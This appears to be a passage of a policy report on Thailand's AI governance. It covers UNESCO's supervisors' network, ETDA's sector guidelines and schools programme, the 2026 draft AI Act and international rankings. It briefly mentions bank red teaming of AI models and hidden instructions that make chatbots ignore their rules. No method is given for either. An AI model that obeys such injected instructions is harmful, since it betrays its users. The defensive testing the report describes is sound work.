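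GNAIS offers its members training, case studies and a place to compare methods. UNESCO hopes the network will gradually bring national rules closer together, but the network's published aims do not include the power to inspect companies, investigate complaints or bind its members. If an AI system causes harm in two countries, the network could help their regulators share what they know, but each would have to act under its own law.

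Most of its first year went into getting organised:

- By early October 2025, members had held their first meeting, at UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. They reviewed the terms of reference, work plans and training materials, and the Dutch digital infrastructure authority proposed a structure for sub-groups, the Saudi newspaper Okaz reported.
- UNESCO also held an expert roundtable in Paris on training AI supervisors, which Okaz covered separately.
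- In January 2026, CNPD's *Announcement* (2026) made public its election as co-chair, alongside the Saudi Data and AI Authority (SDAIA).
- On 31 March 2026, UNESCO held an information session in Gabon to recruit members there. One of its local officials said that Gabon would be the first French-speaking African country to join.

These are sensible first steps, but they are about the network itself and do not yet show that a supervisor has handled a case differently because of GNAIS. The session in Gabon also shows how uneven the membership still was nine months after the launch.

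UNESCO launched the Global Network of Civil Society and Academia at the same forum. According to Media Rights Agenda's *UNESCO Launches Networks to Advance Ethical Artificial Intelligence, Public Participation*, the two networks are meant to strengthen ethical governance and help the public take part in making and carrying out AI policy. There is little record of civil society's part in Thailand's own assessment, which shows why this is needed. A network can help such groups share expertise, but national officials still decide whom to invite.

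### The next forum, in Riyadh

UNESCO has held one forum since Bangkok, its fourth. It opened in Riyadh on 15 September 2026 and was due to end two days later, according to Hassan (2026), in *‘Turn shared principles into action,’ Saudi AI chief tells UNESCO forum*. SDAIA hosted it with UNESCO and a Saudi research centre for AI ethics, during the country's Global AI Week. Within about a year of joining GNAIS, Saudi Arabia was co-chairing it and hosting the forum.

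The 2026 forum in Riyadh covered much the same subject. Åsa Regnér, UNESCO's deputy director-general, told delegates that governance was struggling to keep up with AI and that the forum would look for ways to put ethical principles into practice, as Xinhua's *UNESCO's AI ethics forum opens in Riyadh, calls for practical governance* (2026) reported. SDAIA's president, Abdullah bin Sharaf Alghamdi, wanted countries to share common principles but adapt their policies to national priorities and culture, much as ETDA proposes to do through the AIGPC.

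## How does Chaichana say Thailand is applying the Recommendation, and what has followed?

On 10 July 2025, two weeks after the Bangkok forum, Chaichana Mitrpant told a UNESCO session in Geneva that ETDA was turning the Recommendation into guidelines for different parts of the economy, with help from existing regulators. Thailand had put off a general AI law. By late 2026 this work had reached some banks and schools, but there was no clear sign that the cabinet had adopted ETDA's guideline for government agencies. ETDA had also resumed work on a law, and its new draft is much stricter than its guidelines.

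### A bill that divided victims and developers

Chaichana told the session that the Recommendation was very clear but difficult to apply in Thailand, according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *WSIS Action Line C10* (2025). ETDA therefore used the Recommendation's values, principles and policy areas as a guide, but still had to work out what each one meant in Thailand.

Thailand had drafted an AI bill about two years earlier. People who had suffered from fraud or defects supported it, but Thai developers opposed it because they were new to the field and expected legal duties to raise their costs. The European Union's AI Act was not yet in effect, and Thailand decided to "wait and see".

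In the meantime, ETDA set up its AI Governance Center to monitor the risks. The agency did not yet have a full picture of AI risks worldwide, so it created an international policy advisory panel of experts in fields such as law, business, technology, political science and medicine. It then published a guideline on AI governance and, later, one on generative AI.

ETDA dates the center to 2022 in its July 2026 review of AI Governance Week, so the center may be older than the dispute over the bill. ETDA had also held a public consultation on principles for a new AI law from 9 May to 23 June 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation. Leesa-nguansuk (2025) reported in *An intelligent approach to AI governance* that Sak Segkhoonthod, a senior adviser at ETDA, said enforcement had so far relied on guidelines and Thailand needed a law. ETDA planned to send the principles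 to the cabinet by the end of July. In Geneva, Chaichana mentioned only the earlier bill, so the audience could easily have thought that Thailand had settled on guidelines.

### Four groups, four methods

Chaichana wanted a different method for each group:

- **Government agencies.** The cabinet can give them orders, so ETDA asked it to adopt the AI governance guideline for them.
- **Companies with a regulator.** ETDA helps the regulator write a guideline for its own sector. The Bank of Thailand, the central bank, was drafting one for banks that drew on ETDA's.
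- **Small and medium-sized firms.** Chaichana said these had no regulator for this purpose, so ETDA offered them tools and workshops.
- **Citizens.** ETDA tries to teach them about AI, because Chaichana feared that the weakest link could bring down the whole system.

Chaichana wanted the Recommendation to be "localized, customized, but not compromised". A regulator could decide which risks mattered in its sector and how tightly to control them, as long as it kept to the Recommendation's values and principles. ETDA could not make these decisions alone, he said, because it lacked expertise in areas such as medicine, energy and banking.

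ETDA's Thai AI EIA Playbook is a good example of what he meant. It adapts UNESCO's Ethical Impact Assessment into steps for Thai organisations. They set a goal, identify the people affected, assess the risks, put safeguards in place, name who is responsible and monitor the system once it is in use.

The "not compromised" part is harder to check because the Recommendation leaves conflicts between its principles to case-by-case judgement. A regulator could give little weight to transparency and still say it had followed the text. Chaichana did not name anyone who would review the sector guidelines for such compromises.

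### What became of the four methods?

The cabinet order should have been the simplest, because it needed neither a new law nor any company's consent. In July 2025 Chaichana said work on the order was still going on, and no announcement of cabinet approval seems to have followed. The change of government that summer may have delayed it. The order would have been especially useful because Thai purchasing rules require no human rights check.

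Banking has moved further. TB-CERT, the banking sector's cybersecurity group, had worked with the Bank of Thailand on tighter requirements for AI in transactions, according to PostToday's *เจาะลึกทิศทางไทย ขับเคลื่อน AI อย่างปลอดภัยและมีความรับผิดชอบ* (2026). It had also started red teaming, in which testers attack an AI model to find its weaknesses before criminals do. Banks have good reason to take such requirements seriously because the central bank supervises them. But these measures are mainly about security, so they would help customers targeted by fraudsters more than those refused a loan by a biased model.

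ETDA has produced plenty of material for smaller firms. Its self-assessment tools include an AI Readiness Scan, and it planned a sandbox, a controlled setting for testing, according to PostToday's *เปิดแนวทางธรรมาภิบาล AI ในอุตสาหกรรมต่างๆ จากต่างประเทศมาถึงไทย* (2026). ETDA also advises organisations to decide who is in charge of AI, plan for its risks, and oversee each system from data input to the handling of that data when the service closes. More than 1,000 people attended AI Governance Week 2026 in person and over 24,000 watched online, with practical workshops run by Google, Huawei, Microsoft and Meta.

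It is much less clear how many firms have changed what they do. The RAM report found limited adoption of Thailand's non-binding ethics guidelines in 2025, especially by small and medium-sized platforms, and UNESCO described implementation as fragmented. Attendance figures cannot show whether this has improved, because a firm can watch a webinar or complete a scan without changing its practices. ETDA could find out by asking a sample of firms whether they had assessed a system's risks, and whether they had changed or abandoned any system as a result.

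### AI in schools

ETDA's work with schools is the best documented part of its effort to educate citizens. In July 2026 it held a focus group on AI in education with the Office of the Basic Education Commission, which runs state schools, the teaching institute IPST, UNICEF Thailand and Silpakorn University. Chaichana said that AI could support personalised learning and make teaching more effective, but that schools also had to protect pupils' data and rights, reduce bias and make access fair, particularly for vulnerable children (Bangkokbiznews, 2026). More than 100 people took part, including teachers, parents and civil society, a broader mix than UNESCO recorded at the feedback sessions for the RAM assessment.

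On 10 September 2026 ETDA, IPST, the schools commission, the national agency for school quality and Silpakorn University signed an agreement to expand the work. ETDA and IPST had agreed on an AI ethics curriculum for teachers a year earlier, and by the time of the signing there was a 20-hour course in nine modules. It covers how AI works, how to judge its output, and issues such as privacy, safety and bias. The partners had also written handbooks for school heads, teachers and parents. According to a press release on the news site newswit (2026), the course had reached 100 schools, 100 lead teachers, a network of 2,400 other teachers and at least 4,800 pupils.

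These figures are exactly 24 teachers per lead teacher and two pupils per teacher, so they may be programme minimums rather than a count of people taught. Even so, the schools work has produced a course, handbooks and a first group of schools within about a year. The partners now plan a centre for AI governance in education and a place where teachers, pupils and developers can try AI tools before schools adopt them widely.

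### Ethics as a vaccine

An audience member in Geneva asked how ethics differs from regulation. Chaichana compared ethics to a vaccine, which protects everyone from threats if everyone takes it. A law is like a requirement to be vaccinated, and sets the minimum that a country has agreed on after consulting those involved.

The vaccine comparison explains why he cares about small firms and ordinary users, since a few careless ones can harm many others. It also makes a better case for a law than he may have intended. A vaccine usually protects the person who takes it, so people have a selfish reason to want it. But a company that tests its hiring software for bias pays for the test, and job applicants get most of the benefit. Fewer companies will volunteer to test than if they got that benefit themselves, and the careless ones are probably the least likely to.

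Another speaker, the philosopher Mira Wolf-Bauwens, had seen something similar at IBM, where she had founded a research group on responsible quantum computing. She spent a year interviewing colleagues about their motives, and they told her privately that they did not want to exaggerate what their machines could do. She then heard some of them tell clients at conferences that the machines could already solve their problems. This is one person's experience at one company in a different field, but Thai AI developers also have to sell their products.

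Chaichana also worried about the burden on small developers. He suggested that experts could track new threats and weaknesses globally and pass on the results, so that each small firm would not have to assess every risk itself. This should work well for technical risks that many products share, such as hidden instructions that make a chatbot ignore its rules, because one team can study the problem and publish a test for everyone.

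A shared list would work less well for risks that depend on where a firm uses the system. A lender can learn from the list that credit models may discriminate, but it still has to check its own model on its own customers. A sector regulator could save lenders some of this work by providing a standard test and explaining what counts as a bad result.

### Guidelines first, or a law?

Around 2023, there was a fairly good case for starting with sector guidelines. A central bank knows more about lending than ETDA does, and it can revise a guideline faster than parliament can amend a law. Thailand had few AI developers, and a badly designed law could have driven some of them out before anyone knew which duties were useful. Dafna Feinholz, the UNESCO official who chaired the Geneva session, said that non-binding texts can last longer because they address ethical problems rather than particular technologies.

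But guidelines work best where a regulator already has power over the companies involved. They have much less effect on an employer that screens job applicants with AI or a small platform that recommends products, and they give the public no new rights. In *รู้จัก GIRAI….เมื่อโลกก้าวข้าม Responsible AI บนกระดาษ*, a column on the Global Index on Responsible AI, which compares how countries govern the technology, Suntharanurak (2026) reported that about 78% of the frameworks in developing countries were non-binding. In those countries, the index found evidence that governments had put only 45% of frameworks into practice, compared with 55% worldwide.

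Thailand also has some experience with binding rules. A royal decree already requires digital platforms to disclose the main parameters of their algorithms, and ETDA enforces it. In August 2026 the agency said it would supervise platforms more closely in 2027, according to the Thai news site SpringNews (2026). In the same article, Chaichana described ETDA as both a regulator and a facilitator.

The two approaches are compatible. A short law could set a few duties for everyone and leave the details to sector regulators. Those duties could include telling people when AI has helped decide their case and giving them a way to challenge the result. Such a law would also fit Chaichana's view of law as an agreed minimum. Waiting made sense while ETDA was still learning about the risks, but it became harder to justify after the assessors found limited adoption and ETDA's own adviser called for a law.

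### The 2026 draft

ETDA released a new draft AI Act in July 2026. The law firm Baker McKenzie (2026) dated the release to 9 July, when the public consultation opened, but Tilleke & Gibbins' *Thailand Releases New Draft Artificial Intelligence Act* (2026) dated it to 2 July. The consultation closed on 14 August. On 18 November PostToday still described ETDA as pushing for Thailand's first AI law, so the draft has not yet become law.

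The draft covers AI that affects people in Thailand, even if the company is abroad. According to Tilleke & Gibbins, its main provisions are:

- **Bans** on AI that manipulates people through subliminal techniques, and on AI that causes broad, unfair discrimination by processing irrelevant data.
- **Duties for high-risk systems.** Providers must make them fair, transparent and subject to meaningful human control. Organisations that use them must manage the risks, keep logs for at least six months and report unforeseen dangers.
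- **Labels.** Developers must put machine-readable marks in AI-generated images, audio and video. People who publish AI content on sensitive subjects, such as elections or investments, must disclose it.
- **Strict liability.** Those responsible for an AI system are jointly liable for the damage it causes, even if they were not negligent. The only defences are force majeure, the victim's own conduct and compliance with an official order.
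- **Penalties** of 1 to 5 million baht. The regulator can also ask a court to suspend a service, recall a product or block a system in Thailand.

The liability rule would settle much of the earlier dispute in favour of victims, who would no longer have to prove fault or argue over whether software counts as a product. The draft gives developers some relief by exempting research and development before a product's release and creating a sandbox for regulated sectors. But a small Thai developer could still have to pay for harm that it had taken reasonable care to prevent. The largest fine, about $150,000, would have little effect on a global technology company, but a court order blocking its service would be far more serious.

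The draft also keeps much of Chaichana's sector approach. Tun-atiruj (2026) explained in *Thailand draft AI bill blends EU-inspired framework with Thai regulatory approach* that it relies heavily on sector regulators and leaves many of the main duties to later decrees and guidance. This would give regulators firmer legal backing and let them adapt the rules to their own fields, but companies and the public would not know what many of the rules require until the decrees appear. The provisions on risk control and serious incidents would take effect 180 days after the law's publication, which is not long if the government has yet to write the details.

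Royal decrees would designate systems as high risk if they affect national security, health, the environment, energy, telecommunications, transport or public utilities. The list omits finance, education and employment, although AI can do serious harm in all three. A rejected loan applicant might therefore still depend on the Bank of Thailand's rules, and a job applicant might have no sector regulator to turn to. Tilleke & Gibbins listed complaint handling among the subjects for official guidelines, but no individual right to contest an automated decision. The assessors found the same gap in the PDPA. ETDA could add this right in the next version of the draft.

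### Thailand in the 2026 rankings

Thailand came 60th out of 135 countries and jurisdictions in the Global Index on Responsible AI 2026, with 36.99 points out of 100. The index measures how well a country governs AI, not how advanced its technology is. It covers laws and policies, what the government does to carry them out, the role of civil society, and basic conditions such as the rule of law, labour rights and access to information.

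The world average was about 35 points, and the average for developing countries about 27, according to PostToday's July 2026 article on the index. Thailand was fifth in ASEAN, behind Singapore (45.21), Vietnam (41.56), Indonesia (38.83) and Malaysia (38.54). It was less than two points behind Indonesia and Malaysia, so its rank among the three does not mean much.

Thailand scored only 19.55 for the involvement of civil society and 29.57 for AI policy. The first score is consistent with how little is recorded about civil society's part in the RAM assessment. The index's six priorities for Thailand include a public register of the AI systems that government agencies use and better standards for buying them. By contrast, UNESCO's assessors had made a procurement guideline a low priority.

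The data cover November 2023 to September 2025, so they include the Bangkok forum and the period of Chaichana's Geneva speech, but not the 2026 draft law or most of the schools programme. The next edition will be a better test of the draft law and the schools programme.

In November 2026 Thailand ranked 43rd out of 70 economies in the World Digital and AI Ranking by IMD, a Swiss business school, according to Thailand Business News' *Thailand Ranks 43rd in Global Digital and AI Ranking as Governance Lags* (2026). The ranking covers digital technology and AI more broadly, and governance was one of Thailand's weaker points. IMD had just overhauled the ranking, so comparisons with earlier years could be misleading.

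Thailand is in the upper half of the first ranking and the lower half of the second. IMD compares about half as many economies and probably leaves out many poorer ones, so the difference does not mean that Thailand governs AI better than it uses it.
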